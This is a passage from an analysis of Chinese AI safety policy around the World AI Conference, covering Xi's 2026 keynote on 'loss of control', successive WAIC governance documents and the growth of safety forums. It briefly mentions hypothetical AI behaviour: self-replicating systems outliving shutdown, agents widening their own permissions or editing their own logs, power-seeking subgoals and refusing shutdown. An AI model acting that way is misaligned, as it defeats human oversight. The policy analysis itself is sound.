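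Two of the three purposes of these systems were to strengthen what the official English calls "the line of security" (安全底线) and to prevent abuse and malicious use. Sheehan prefers to translate the Chinese phrase as "safety bottom-line", because Chinese officials use "bottom-line thinking" when they discuss national security and other matters in which some outcomes are unacceptable.

The third purpose, keeping AI **"always under human control" (始终处于人类控制之下)**, leaves much less room for interpretation than "controllable" does, because it specifies control by humans rather than by the state or the Party. Sheehan believes the phrase first appeared in 2021, in a set of ethical norms from an expert committee under the science ministry. It then appeared in the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi launched in 2023, three years before he spoke at WAIC, and it has recurred in official documents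 since.

**The "overstretching" of national security (泛化国家安全概念).** Still under the heading of risk, Xi turned from human control to other countries' conduct. He said all should oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, and should oppose any country's placing its own security above that of others. He named no country. Sheehan calls the line a "not too subtle dig at the US", and the context supports that reading. SCMP's *Xi Jinping calls for 'openness', opposes 'one country' rule in AI* (2026) linked the speech to Washington's strict export controls on advanced semiconductors, which American governments justify on grounds of national security.

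The clause changes the balance of the passage, whose first four sentences concern the dangers of AI and whose last concerns the danger of American policy. The same Chinese word, *anquan*, appears in both parts. A foreign government that welcomed the first part would find itself accused in the second. The principle may also be inconvenient for China. Alvin Wang Graylin, another contributor to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, cites press reports from that July that Beijing was considering export restrictions on its own most advanced models. Such restrictions would be the kind of measure that Xi had just condemned.

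Xi returned to safety when he described China's own record. The official translators wrote that China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development". In Chinese he said that China gives development and *anquan* equal weight (发展和安全并重), so the English makes safety sound more important than the original does. He then compared AI to a *qianlima* (千里马), a legendary horse that could cover a thousand *li* in a day, and said it must run both fast and steadily. Such a horse is something its owner wants and only needs to ride well, whereas Hinton had compared AI at the same conference a year earlier to a tiger cub that might kill its owner.

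**Measures to forestall loss of control (防范失控的措施).** The word *shikong*, "loss of control", appeared only in the next-to-last paragraph of the speech. Xi introduced it with a classical saying about wise people who change with the times. Sheehan paraphrased Xi as warning that the speech set out the current plan, and that China must be ready to change the plan if the technology changes course. He found this language significantly stronger than the usual official talk of flexible governance.

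The official English then reads "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". The Chinese sentence uses the pattern *yue ... yue* (越……越), or "the more ... the more". The faster AI advances, the more firmly people must set its direction, the more precisely they must regulate it, and the more promptly they must improve their measures against loss of control. The English mentions both the speed and the measures but omits the link between them. In the Chinese wording, a sudden acceleration in AI would by itself be a reason to do more.

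Xi did not say who might lose control of what. Sheehan cautions that the word has also been used for industrial systems going wrong. The context suggests the broader meaning here, because Xi was talking about the progress of AI as a whole and had already said that humans must always control it. But he did not describe how control might be lost or estimate how likely that was, and he proposed no red line and did not mention biological or chemical weapons. He spoke of improving measures as if they were already in place, whereas Sheehan's understanding is that work on testing for and preventing loss of control is still at a fairly early stage.

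### Two other speeches of 2026

Xi had already spoken about the risks of new technology twice that year, to Chinese audiences. On 30 January he led a Politburo study session on "future industries". At these sessions an outside expert lectures the leadership, and Xi then gives his own views. The lecturer was Yu Xiaohui of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government-affiliated institute. The Washington think tank CSIS translated the official summary in *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026). Near the end, the summary says officials should balance development and security and "guard against related risks", so that regulation leaves industry lively but well managed. The only risk it specifies is that future industries take a long time to mature and may not be profitable.

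Rebecca Arcesati nonetheless writes in DigiChina's collection that Xi "sounded the alarm" about loss of control at that session, in a discussion of future technologies in general. The official summary contains no such warning. Arcesati may be relying on the speech itself, which the Party journal *Qiushi* printed months later and Sinocism translated as *Forward-Looking Planning and Development of Future Industries* (Xi, 2026). According to the Chinese text, Xi discussed technologies including quantum computing, nuclear fusion, brain–computer interfaces and robots with AI. If Arcesati is right about January, Xi raised loss of control with the leadership half a year before he did so in Shanghai, and the public learned of it only later.

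Xi gave the second speech on 8 July, nine days before the keynote, to the country's leading scientists and engineers in the Great Hall of the People in Beijing. Xinhua's *Xi calls for advancing Chinese modernization through sci-tech innovation* (2026) describes the event as a joint meeting of the national science awards, the two academies and the China Association for Science and Technology. Tracking People's Daily's *Xi's 6-Point Agenda for China's Science & Technology Advancement* includes long extracts from the speech. Most of it concerned research funding, young talent and the use of science in industry. The sixth and last point was ethics and security. Xi said AI and other frontier technologies were developing ever faster, and that their "double-edged sword" effect was "increasingly apparent".

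Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) interpreted this as a change of tone from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong". "Increasingly apparent" does describe something happening now. But the image of a double-edged sword covers AI's benefits as well as its risks, so Xi was saying that both were becoming more apparent, and he cited no harm that AI had done.

In this speech, Xi asked for risk assessment, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, nearly the same list he would give in his Shanghai keynote. In Beijing he applied it to the security of science and technology generally. He had just named the life sciences alongside AI as a field that needed ethical standards, and in the same sentence as the list he asked for better protection of critical sites and facilities. The list was therefore a standard set of tools that he later applied to AI, which supports Sheehan's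 advice not to read it as a plan for stopping runaway machines.

Xi also told the scientists that China should increase its "discourse power", meaning its influence over the wording of international rules. He did not use that expression in Shanghai, where he spoke to foreign guests about consensus and solidarity. He used *shikong* in Shanghai but not in the sixth point of the Beijing speech. Xinhua published the Shanghai keynote in full, so it was addressed to Chinese officials too, and the warning was probably not meant only for foreigners. The study session in January also suggests this, if Arcesati's account is correct.

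### How much analysts make of it

Paul Triolo, a consultant who attended the 2025 and 2026 conferences, reads the most into Xi's remarks. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* he calls Xi's reference to AI safety "groundbreaking" and takes it as a sign that outsiders should treat China's safety researchers as serious counterparts. He writes that *anquan* has more often meant public safety and social stability in China, but he saw signs at the conference that this was starting to change. He quotes a leading safety researcher who joked that Xi's comments "could have been written by me". Xi's phrases about human control and loss of control could plausibly have come from a safety researcher, but those about monitoring and emergency response could also have come from a censor.

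Arcesati interprets the keynote more cautiously. It contains Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI, which Arcesati takes to mean that AI systems may go astray. But Arcesati is not sure that China's leaders are worried about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The best hint of such a worry is the phrase "inherent and secondary risks", which could refer to faults in how developers design models.

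An essay that *Qiushi* published the day before the speech suggests another interpretation. Sheehan gives its title as "Let Technology Forever Remain a Tool of Humans", and Xi also called AI a "trusted tool". Arcesati reads the essay as describing a wider idea of human control, in which people must keep their own judgement and power. On that view, a country could lose control by leaving its thinking to AI systems, even if they worked as instructed. Many Western researchers share this worry, but it calls for different remedies from those for AI that doesn't follow instructions, and more of them would be needed in schools and offices than in laboratories.

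Xi's third proposal supports Arcesati's doubt. Its passage on protecting the world's cultures includes a call to "shape the values of AI with humanity's common values". This is the line in the speech that sounds most like alignment, but "humanity's common values" is an established slogan of Xi's diplomacy, and he was asking that AI not impose one civilisation's outlook on the rest. That is a separate matter from whether a model would obey its operators, because a model with diverse values could still refuse to shut down.

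Xiaomeng Lu makes a more modest claim, that there was a "subtle but meaningful posture shift", because Xi moved safety up from its usual place at the end. The order of proposals fits this account, as governance came last of three in both of Li's speeches and risk came second of four in 2026. Xi's speech to the scientists fits less well. Lu counts it as part of the shift because Xi gave AI safety more attention there, but safety was still the last of his six points. Lu leaves open whether the new posture is strategic or opportunistic.

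Graylin left the same conference with nearly the opposite impression to Triolo's. People close to the regulators told him that "safety" in practice means security and control of information, and he found that loss of control was largely absent from companies' priorities. He expects foreign proposals about loss of control to get nowhere. His sources are unnamed and were describing habits formed before Xi spoke, so their accounts are better evidence of how much the bureaucracy would have to change to act on the speech than of what the speech meant.

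Lu's reading fits the wording best. Xi gave risk more space and prominence than Li had, as far as the summaries of Li's speeches allow a comparison, and he added one strong word. His remedies were familiar, and the commitment to human control dated from 2023. "Groundbreaking" is fair only if it refers to the speaker and the venue.

That may matter more than how new the text is. Sheehan points out that people throughout the Chinese system use Xi's words to advance their own aims, in fights over regulation and in applications for large grants, and that much of this speech's wording remains open to interpretation. A laboratory that wants money to test whether models resist being shut down can now quote the president, as can an official who wants tighter checks on what chatbots say.

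## What the conference's documents ask for

Xi's list of remedies reappeared almost word for word in the statement that China issued as chair of the 2026 conference. Organisers, forums and ministries have released texts at WAIC since the first conference. These texts can go into more detail than a speech and can include proposals that no leader would make personally. None of the six main texts is legally binding, so the table shows whom each one addresses.

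| Document | Issued by | Addressed to | Risks named | Measures asked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai Initiative for Safe and Secure AI Development, 2018 | Experts and academicians at a safety forum | AI practitioners | Machines that improve or copy themselves; loss of privacy; unfair algorithms; military abuse | Risk assessment and oversight of critical processes; rules for sharing responsibility |
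| AI Security and Rule of Law Guidelines, 2019 | Two WAIC forums | Lawmakers, regulators and companies | Technical flaws, bias and opaque algorithms; data theft; unemployment; unclear liability | Tests of key applications; explainable systems; data laws; insurance |
| Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance, 2024 | The conference | All countries | Misuse of personal data; hacking; disinformation; use by terrorists and criminals | Testing by level of risk; ethics reviews; AI that people can review, monitor and trace |
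| Global AI Governance Action Plan, 2025 | The conference | Governments, companies, researchers and others | Misuse; bias; poor data protection; energy use | Risk testing; sharing of threat information; emergency response; mutually recognised safety assessments |
| Chair's Statement, 2026 | China, as chair | Countries and leading AI companies | Attacks on critical infrastructure; systemic risks; faults in agents; terrorism and crime; job losses | Monitoring, early warning and emergency response; guardrails for large models; limits on agents' authority |
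| Initiative on AI agents, 2026 | The internet regulator (CAC) and other bodies | International partners | Safety, ethics and data protection in agents | Common technical standards; safety governance over an agent's whole life |

### Machines that copy themselves

The oldest document, the Shanghai Initiative of 18 September 2018, comes closest to the fears of AI safety researchers. It asked for risk assessment and oversight of "critical processes like self-improvement and self-replication of machines", as He reported. A program that copies itself may keep running after its operators switch off the original. Seven years later, Zheng Nanning warned about self-improvement on the main stage. The declaration, plan and statement of 2024 to 2026 mention neither self-improvement nor self-replication.

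The clause was an exception even at the forum that produced it. The organisers had called the session "Focus on intelligent safety, guard humanity's future", but most of the dangers that *Wenhui Bao* reported from it were more immediate. One was the case of Cambridge Analytica, which used Facebook data to infer Americans' politics, religion and drug use. Another was the "black box", an algorithm whose decisions nobody can check. The newspaper gave three reasons why checking is hard: companies treat their algorithms as trade secrets, the public could not understand the code even if it were published, and some systems are too complex even for the programmers who built them. Full openness by companies would remove only the first obstacle, and the third matters most for loss of control.

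The article also argued that a state that chose to hold back on AI would put itself in danger, because AI can quickly widen the gap in power between countries. According to the newspaper, the initiative's drafters saw hidden dangers but believed that more thought and effort were needed on how to deal with them.

A second initiative, on AI and the rule of law, followed on 19 September. More than 250 guests, including a vice-mayor of Shanghai, attended the seminar where it was released. Experts there wanted China to write AI laws and ethical norms and to develop the ability to assess and control the technology's safety.

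In July 2019, Shanghai's new advisory committee of experts from universities, institutes and companies issued a text with nearly the same name as the first initiative, according to the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Industry Security Expert Advisory Committee was established* (2019). Five of the text's eight headings (the future, clear responsibilities, privacy, fair algorithms and peaceful use) match points that He had reported ten months earlier. The city presented the text as the committee's first, but the overlap suggests that the committee took over the forum's work, perhaps with changes. The city's notice lists only the headings, so it does not show whether the text kept the clause on self-replication.

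A deputy secretary-general of the city government spoke at the committee's launch, and staff from the central government's cyberspace office attended. SHINE's *Shanghai moves to beef up online security* called the result a government initiative. It reported demands for stronger data protection laws, interpretable algorithms, and caution in military uses of AI. The committee could only advise, but the city government had at least not distanced itself from the safety forum's concerns.

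### Liability for a tool

Two forums of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference put their names to the Guidelines, which are dated 30 August 2019, the day after Jack Ma told Elon Musk that machines could never control people. The Guidelines are much more cautious than Ma was. They call for a system to assess the quality of AI software, tests of important applications, and supervision by both companies and the state. They also call for developers to keep adjusting their algorithms to fit human values. The problem described a few paragraphs earlier is bias among the people who design algorithms, although the request sounds like alignment.

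Their section on liability comes closest to the idea of a machine acting for itself. It lists four ways an AI product might cause a legal wrong: careless use, deliberate abuse, hacking, and the behaviour of future systems with "self-learning" and "self-awareness". The drafters proposed a conventional remedy. They wrote that present AI is "weak" and its products are tools, so designers, producers, operators and users should be liable for harm in proportion to their fault. Where nobody could have foreseen a danger, insurance should spread the cost.

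This approach works for a delivery robot that knocks someone over, but it would work poorly for a catastrophe, because no insurer could pay for one and there might be no court left to apportion the fault. The drafters were among lawyers, writing for a rule-of-law forum, and they treated AI as a problem that lawyers know how to handle. At the same forum, the Shanghai Law Society released a survey of AI law meant to support "safe, credible, controllable and sustainable" growth, according to the Information Office of Shanghai Municipality's *Blue book on global AI rule of law released* (2019).

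The documents therefore show that the early conference addressed risk. Its forums produced at least three texts on the subject in two years. The texts mostly left out catastrophe, and that omission continued for some time. In 2020 Xue Lan, the head of the national expert committee on AI governance, urged companies to collect less data, according to Yicai Global's *China’s AI Principles Have Met With Initial Success, National Committee’s Head Says*. In July 2023, seven months after ChatGPT's release, a forum released ethical guidelines and a risk assessment. SHINE's *Ethical guidelines, risk assessment on AI released at WAIC* reports that the speaker from UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and culture, warned there about discrimination and carbon emissions.

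### Who "we" are

Before 2024, the texts came from forums and experts. The Shanghai Declaration was the first to come from the conference as a whole, but its status is still unclear. Chen Jining, Shanghai's Party secretary, announced it at the opening ceremony, according to Concordia AI (2024). The city's website credits the text to its foreign affairs office. *Call for international cooperation in growth and governance of AI* (Zhu, 2024) described the declaration as representing China's stance.

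Thome refers to the Declaration's "signatories", which suggests a treaty or at least a list of names, but the text has no such list. It uses "we" throughout, as in "we agree" and "we underline", without specifying whether the word means China, the organisers or everyone present. The third reading would be the most flattering to the hosts, but it has the least support.

The Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024) refers to "unprecedented challenges, especially in terms of safety and ethics". Its section on safety begins with data security and privacy, and goes on to hacking, disinformation and the use of AI by terrorists and organised crime. These risks all come from what people do with AI or to it. The declaration also calls for respect for human decision-making and supervision, but it does not describe a system that might escape human control.

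The 2025 Action Plan gives more space to measures and less to dangers. Only the tenth of thirteen points in the full text, Xinhua's *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), deals mainly with safety. It calls for research into risks, without specifying which ones, and for AI that is easier to interpret. Other points cover data centres, standards, energy and help for poorer countries. The city's summary, Shanghai Municipal Government's *Key global AI governance initiatives unveiled at WAIC 2025* (2025), presents the plan as a programme of open sharing and "bold experimentation" and does not mention testing or emergency response.

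The plan's point on open source includes a safety provision. It calls for technical security guidelines for open-source communities and the free flow of "non-sensitive" technical resources. This implies that some resources are sensitive, and somebody would have to decide which. A model's published weights could be classed either way. For Chinese developers, whose leading models are mostly open-weight, that decision would matter more than anything else in the plan. A separate initiative on open-source AI was launched at the same opening ceremony, and the city's summary describes it in terms of shared innovation and respect for intellectual property.

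The chair's statement of 2026 devotes more space to risk, with four consecutive points out of fifteen on the subject and a fifth on job losses. The text published by Jiemian is also more specific about where damage might occur. It warns that advances in frontier AI pose potential threats to critical infrastructure in finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport. An attack that shut down a country's power grid for weeks could kill a great many people, so this point at least borders on catastrophic risk. But it treats the danger as a computer security problem, and the statement does not mention biological or chemical weapons. The statement also omits "loss of control", the phrase that drew the most attention in Xi's speech, though it keeps his milder wording that AI must always remain under human control.

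Unlike the earlier texts, the same point asks a particular group to act. "Global leading AI enterprises" should conduct research prudently, fit their models with guardrails and deploy them safely. In July 2026 that group included several American companies and a few Chinese ones. DigiChina's introduction to its collection mentions "tit-for-tat cybersecurity measures aimed at frontier models" between the two countries that summer, so the drafters may well have had American models in mind when they wrote about threats to infrastructure. A Chinese regulator could still quote the sentence about leading enterprises to a Chinese laboratory.

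### Testing and emergency response, year by year

The demand for testing, in its present form, predates all three texts. The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, had already proposed testing AI according to its level of risk. Under this principle, a system for diagnosing cancer should face harder tests than one for recommending songs.

The 2024 Shanghai Declaration repeated the proposal and left each country to carry it out according to its own conditions. A government could comply by writing any test it chose, and the declaration did not require it to share the results.

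The 2025 plan was meant to connect these national efforts. It again calls for a system of risk testing, and proposes platforms on which countries would recognise one another's safety assessments. Under such an arrangement between China and Brazil, a model that had passed in Shanghai would not need to be tested again in Brasília. The two countries would first have to agree on what makes a good test, which would itself help safety. The arrangement would also make it cheaper to export Chinese models. The plan lists the idea among measures to build developing countries' capacity, next to joint laboratories and events to match suppliers with buyers, so trade was probably at least half the reason for proposing it.

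They also wanted countries to share information about threats and build mechanisms for emergency response. Computer security teams already share warnings when they find a flaw, so that others can repair their systems before an attack. In AI, the flaw might be a way of phrasing questions that gets several companies' models to explain how to make a nerve agent. A warning would let every developer fix the flaw, but it would also tell every recipient how to exploit it. Governments that distrust one another would need to agree on who receives such warnings and how much detail they contain, which the plan does not address.

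Two of the three new measures in 2026 were guardrails on large language models and rules for agents. In practice, guardrails are training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests. Agents must have clearly defined authority to make decisions, limits on their behaviour, and mechanisms to trace their actions and raise the alarm. An agent with authority to book flights, for example, should be unable to sell its owner's shares, and should leave a record if it tries. The rules for agents are the most practical protection against loss of control in any of the three texts, because they restrict what a system can do whatever its aims. They work only if the agent cannot widen its own permissions or edit its own record.

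The third addition was a global mechanism for crisis management and emergency response. The sentence introducing it is about terrorists, extremists and international criminal gangs, so the mechanism would not clearly cover an AI system that slipped out of its developers' control without criminal help.

But the statement also dropped the requests to test AI systems for danger and to share threat information. It asks countries to recognise one another's standards but does not mention safety assessments. A standard sets out what a product should be like and an assessment checks whether the product meets it, so without assessments buyers must rely on the developer's claim that the guardrails work.

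The most likely reason the statement omits testing is Xi's speech. The statement's seventh point follows the keynote's passage on risk item by item, and that passage left out testing. The drafters seem to have preferred matching the president's list to keeping everything from the previous year's plan. If so, little can be inferred about policy from the omission. Still, the statement leaves out the best measure from 2025, which is a loss for anyone who hoped that each year's text would build on the last.

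### Three ministries, three texts

In 2026, government bodies also put out documents under their own names. All came out on 17 July, the day of Xi's keynote.

The CAC's initiative on agents has the strongest regulator behind it. CADE's *China proposes global cooperation initiative for AI agents* (2026) gives its full title as the Global Cooperation Initiative on Mutual Trust, Interconnection and Interoperability of Intelligent Agents. MLex's *China proposes global cooperation initiative for trusted, interoperable AI agents* (2026) lists technical standards, shared infrastructure and cross-border data flows among the initiative's subjects. The title puts trust first, but interconnection and interoperability are both about getting agents to work together. For example, a Chinese purchasing agent should be able to negotiate with a Thai sales agent, and each should be able to check that the other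 is what it claims to be.

Such checks would help with safety, since people cannot hold an agent to its limits if they do not know whose it is. But when agents can reach one another easily, a hijacked or faulty one can also reach more of them. The chair's statement, with its emphasis on boundaries, seems to take more account of this risk.

Johanna Costigan, DigiChina's editor-at-large, points to a section of the initiative on "respecting diverse governance models". For many governments this will be the attractive part, because it promises that nobody will impose foreign rules on them. It also makes it harder for countries to agree on a common limit to agents' authority. If each country decides for itself what an agent may do, an agent that is forbidden to move money by one country can deal with an agent that another country allows to do so.

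The initiative remains a proposal (Digital Policy Alert, *China*, 2026). The CAC had moved faster within China, issuing guidelines on AI agents in May with the planning commission (NDRC) and the industry ministry (Yang, *China issues guidelines to regulate, promote AI agents*, 2026).

The same two partners each brought their own text to Shanghai. The NDRC and other departments issued an eight-part cooperation plan, which ranges from data and computing power to rules, governance and ethics, according to Xinhua's *AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan Released* (2026). Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) describes the plan's purpose as bridging the global "intelligence divide" between countries with advanced AI and those without. The industry ministry guided an ethics plan that calls for tiered control of risks and attention to ethics throughout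 a system's life. Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026) says countries should act on it in light of their national conditions.

On the same day, a regulator wrote about standards for AI agents, a planning agency about supply, and an industry ministry about ethics. Each stayed close to its existing work. None of the three texts was about catastrophic risk, and no ministry at the conference seems to have claimed responsibility for it.

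### No body, no threshold, no date

Concordia AI welcomed the safety provisions of the 2025 Action Plan but doubted their effect, because the plan was issued in the conference's name and not directly by the central government, and nobody had publicly named a government body to carry it out. The conference itself lasts only three or four days and has no inspectors or budget for testing foreign models.

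The chair's statement calls for a global emergency mechanism but does not assign anyone to run it. It reports the signing of the agreement to found WAICO, the new intergovernmental organisation, but describes WAICO's purpose as helping developing countries catch up in AI.

There has been some follow-up research. The 2025 conference launched a Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, based at Fudan University in Shanghai. A year later, its staff presented a report at WAIC on developments since the Action Plan, *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao et al., 2026). The centre's secretary-general also wrote the most favourable account of the chair's statement, *New Coordinates for Global AI Governance, Read Through a Single Statement* (Yao, 2026), which argues that the statement's fifteen propositions together build a new framework for governing AI. Yao runs an institution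 that WAIC launched, so this conclusion is largely to be expected. The statement covers more subjects than its predecessors, but a framework also needs criteria for identifying violations.

The statement calls for "necessary guardrails" but sets no threshold for when they are necessary. One threshold might be that a company must not release a frontier model that gives a novice working instructions for a pathogen. The statement also sets no date by which countries should have testing systems or companies should have guardrails in place. Chinese planners can set dates when they want results, as they did in the 2017 AI plan.

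The documents' vagueness probably has more to do with their form than with the absence of the government's name. The Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 came from the government itself and is no more precise about testing. The agents initiative carries the CAC's name and is still only an invitation. A host who wants the approval of a hundred countries avoids numbers that any of them might dispute. Many of those countries come to Shanghai for computing power and training, not for limits on models they cannot build.

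Domestic policy offers another explanation. Xiaomeng Lu notes in DigiChina's collection that China focuses on the safety of applications and places only modest requirements on the underlying models. Its diplomats would find it awkward to propose a strict international threshold for frontier models when Chinese companies did not yet have to meet one at home.

Issuing a text in the conference's name has some advantages for the state. It can try out an idea such as mutually recognised safety tests, see how foreigners respond, and drop it the next year without breaking a promise. Experts can also slip in proposals that a ministry would have struck out, as they did with self-replication in 2018. Higher bodies sometimes adopt the wording, as Shanghai's committee seems to have done with the forum's headings in 2019.

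But a company would learn very little from the documents about what it must do differently. Every large developer already has some kind of guardrail on its models and would describe its own research as prudent.

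## How safety sessions moved up the programme

WAIC has held forums on the security, law and ethics of AI since its first edition, but the organisers did not give safety one of the conference's top sessions until 2025. Before then, it was discussed only in smaller forums, among dozens on the programme.

### Security, law and ethics, 2018 to 2023

The 2018 conference included at least two such sessions: the safety forum that produced the initiative on self-replicating machines, and a seminar on AI and the law the next day. A rule-of-law forum followed in 2019, a governance forum in 2021 and an ethics forum in 2023.

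These are the sessions that left a document or were covered by a reporter, and there were probably others. Most of the discussion was about harm from people misusing AI or from companies being careless with it. Sinica Podcast describes China's safety community as having since moved from bias and deepfakes towards CBRN weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) and loss of control. At WAIC, this shift appears between a forum in summer 2023 and another in summer 2024, but the two had different hosts, and the 2024 host works on catastrophic risk.

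### The frontier forum of July 2024

In 2024 the three main forums were "Global AI Governance", "Industrial Development" and "Scientific Frontiers". Safety came up in them, but none was dedicated to it. Concordia AI hosted the Frontier AI Safety and Governance Forum on 5 July as one of the many smaller events.

Zhuang Mudi, a deputy secretary-general of the Shanghai government, nonetheless opened it. Zhuang cited the Bletchley Declaration, the statement on frontier AI risks that China had signed in Britain the year before, and said Shanghai would look into testing large models and into "sandboxes", where companies try out products under a regulator's supervision.

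Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu who now runs an AI institute at Tsinghua University, went further than the other Chinese speakers. His concerns included loss of control, misuse, problems with AI in physical machines, and existential risks from AGI, meaning risks to humanity's survival or its whole future. He proposed tiered regulation, ways to identify AI-generated content, clear red lines, and better channels between countries. He also wanted 10 per cent of AI research and development to go to safety. Ji Weidong, a law professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, supported devoting a third of it to safety.

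Zhang's 10 per cent spending target would be hard to check, especially because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. Concordia AI's English account therefore describes the money as going to "safety/security issues". A company could reach the target by counting what it already spends on filtering forbidden content and keeping out hackers, without funding any research into whether its models can be shut down.

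Gao Wen, the director of Peng Cheng Laboratory, sorted the risks of AGI into technical problems within the systems, dangers that come with further progress, and ethical concerns about how people use the systems. The last group included harm from systems used as intended as well as from misuse. The division resembles the official pair of "inherent and secondary" risks that Xi used two years later, though the resemblance does not show that Gao influenced it. Gao proposed making models easier to interpret, controlling the values they express, setting technical standards and cooperating internationally.

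Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences spoke about red lines and about AI systems that evolve by themselves. He also argued for "harmonious symbiosis", in which people and AI adapt to each other. That idea is in tension with red lines, which people impose on AI without having to change themselves. Xi's later formula, that AI must always remain under human control, is hard to reconcile with symbiosis.

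The technical speakers were the most pessimistic. Researchers from Berkeley, Peking University, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Shanghai AI Lab agreed that existing alignment methods could not ensure that models were safe. Yang Yaodong of Peking University worried about machines that copy and improve themselves, the two processes the experts had singled out in 2018. Dawn Song of Berkeley wanted early detection of agents that derive a dangerous subgoal, such as seeking power, from an innocent goal. Hinton made much the same argument on the main stage a year later.

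Others discussed how to measure the danger. Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, recommended testing for marginal risk. If a model explains how to culture a dangerous bacterium, the tester should ask how much that adds to what a web search would give. Wei Kai of CAICT, the government-affiliated institute, presented a benchmark that covered red lines and social ethics. Qiao Yu of Shanghai AI Lab thought people still understood the risks of large models poorly, and called for more rigorous tests.

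Much of this discussion assumed risk-based governance, which sorts AI systems by how dangerous they are and puts heavier duties on the dangerous ones, as the European Union does. Zhang Linghan, a professor at the China University of Political Science and Law and a member of the United Nations' advisory body on AI, pointed out limitations in that approach and said China was pursuing a "value-based" strategy instead. Regulators would distinguish immediate risks from uncertain future ones, then assess what governance was needed in the short and long term, including for safe development, services and infrastructure. She called China a "leading follower" and said its rules had to help the technology grow while making clear who was legally responsible for it.

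Her position was hard to reconcile with the Shanghai Declaration, which the conference had released the day before and which called for testing by level of risk. It also conflicted with Zhang Ya-Qin's tiers. Nobody has yet observed the danger from AGI, so estimates of its risk are little better than guesses, which is a fair objection to ranking systems by risk. But a government that classes loss of control under "uncertain future impacts" can put off acting on it indefinitely, while Zhang Ya-Qin wanted to start funding the research at once.

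Concordia AI chose these speakers and wrote the account of what they said. It is the main source of reports on safety sessions at WAIC, some of which it organised. The forum is good evidence that well-known Chinese scientists would talk publicly about existential risk, with a city official on the programme, but because Concordia chose the speakers, it does not show how many of their colleagues agreed.

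### A plenary in 2025

On 26 July 2025, the first day of that year's conference, the organisers held two plenary sessions, one on scientific frontiers and the other on "Development and Safety". According to Concordia AI, no main forum or plenary at WAIC had explicitly focused on safety before. CnAISDA, the network of Chinese institutions that had introduced itself in Paris that February as a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, organised the three-hour safety session as its first major public event.

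The state broadcaster also carried the session. CGTN's *Live* (2025), a short notice, included the question of how to balance innovation with "safety oversight" but gave the theme as "AI Development and Security". "Safety" and "security" are both defensible translations of *anquan*, but a foreign viewer might have taken them to mean different topics.

Wu Wei, Shanghai's executive vice-mayor, opened the plenary by calling for countries to agree urgently on AI safety and governance. The next speaker was Huo Fupeng, who ran a centre for innovation-driven development at the NDRC, the economic planning agency. He wanted countries to cooperate on standards and on research into frontier AI safety. He cited Shanghai AI Lab's "45-degree law", the idea that safety should advance in step with capability, as a Chinese example.

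Huo also said that several institutions had established CnAISDA "with the support of the government", which no official had publicly confirmed before. The British and American institutes belong to their governments, but CnAISDA is a coalition of universities, laboratories and think tanks, so foreigners could not be sure whether they were dealing with the Chinese state or only with academics. Huo's statement only partly resolved this, because he did not give CnAISDA any power over companies and "support" could mean anything from funding to permission.

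The speakers' seniority is another reason not to overstate the importance of the promotion. A vice-minister of science and technology and China's climate envoy spoke at the plenary on scientific frontiers, whereas the central government's speaker at the safety plenary was the director of a centre within the NDRC. Ministers and officials from more than 30 countries and international organisations met separately at the conference, and the Chinese account of that meeting focused on closing gaps between rich and poor countries. Risk prevention was on the agenda but received little emphasis.

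The speakers from outside government included Hinton, Bengio and Andrew Yao, whose views were already familiar. Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned that people could misuse advanced AI in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear domains. Scientists had often said this, but it was newer coming from the head of CAICT, which advises ministries, sets standards and evaluates models. If Yu takes the risk seriously, there is a realistic chance that CAICT's testers will check whether a chatbot could help someone make a nerve agent.

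Yu warned about misuse, which is easier for a bureaucracy to accept than loss of control, the other main catastrophic risk. Unlike loss of control, misuse has a human culprit, and every state already has police, export controls and laboratory rules for dealing with such people. Even so, Yu was well ahead of the consensus. In the pledges released at the same plenary, companies mentioned risks in "frontier fields" without defining them.

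Yu also called AI's rapid development a "double-edged sword". Xi used the same expression when he addressed China's scientists a year later, and Yu had by then lectured the Politburo on future industries. But the phrase is a cliché in Chinese as in English, so the shared wording is weak evidence of a link between the two speeches.

### Fifteen forums, then sixteen

The plenary gave safety a more prominent place at WAIC but did not much change its share of the programme. Concordia AI counted 15 forums on AI safety and governance in 2024 and 16 in 2025, when the conference had more than 100 smaller forums. Classifying one event differently could account for the increase. The category is also broad, since a governance forum may deal only with copyright or with data centres for poor countries.

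Concordia AI has an interest in safety and governance looking important, and it runs forums of the kind it was counting. This conflict of interest is less of a worry because it reported that the amount of safety and governance content had stayed "roughly consistent", rather than surged.

China Daily reports that the 2026 conference had 158 forums in total, but not how many concerned safety. Sixth Tone's *At World AI Forum, Four Signs China’s AI Industry Is Growing Up* reports that applications had the most forums, followed by computing power. Safety therefore ranked third at best, although the president had spoken about it at the opening.

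### Five sessions in three days

In 2026 safety appeared in several parts of the programme, under different hosts.

| Date | Session | Run by | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 July | Scientific Frontiers forum | Shanghai AI Lab, with guidance from the science ministry | AI in research; the limits that safety requires |
| 17 July | Global AI Governance and Sustainable Development | Fudan University and its governance centre | Ethics; help for developing countries |
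| 18 July | From Consensus to Action | Tsinghua University's governance institute and partners | Paths to global governance |
| 18 July | Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure (closed) | CnAISDA | Evaluation, standards and cooperation |
| 19 July | Frontier and Agentic AI Safety Forum | Concordia AI | Risk monitoring; loss of control over agents |

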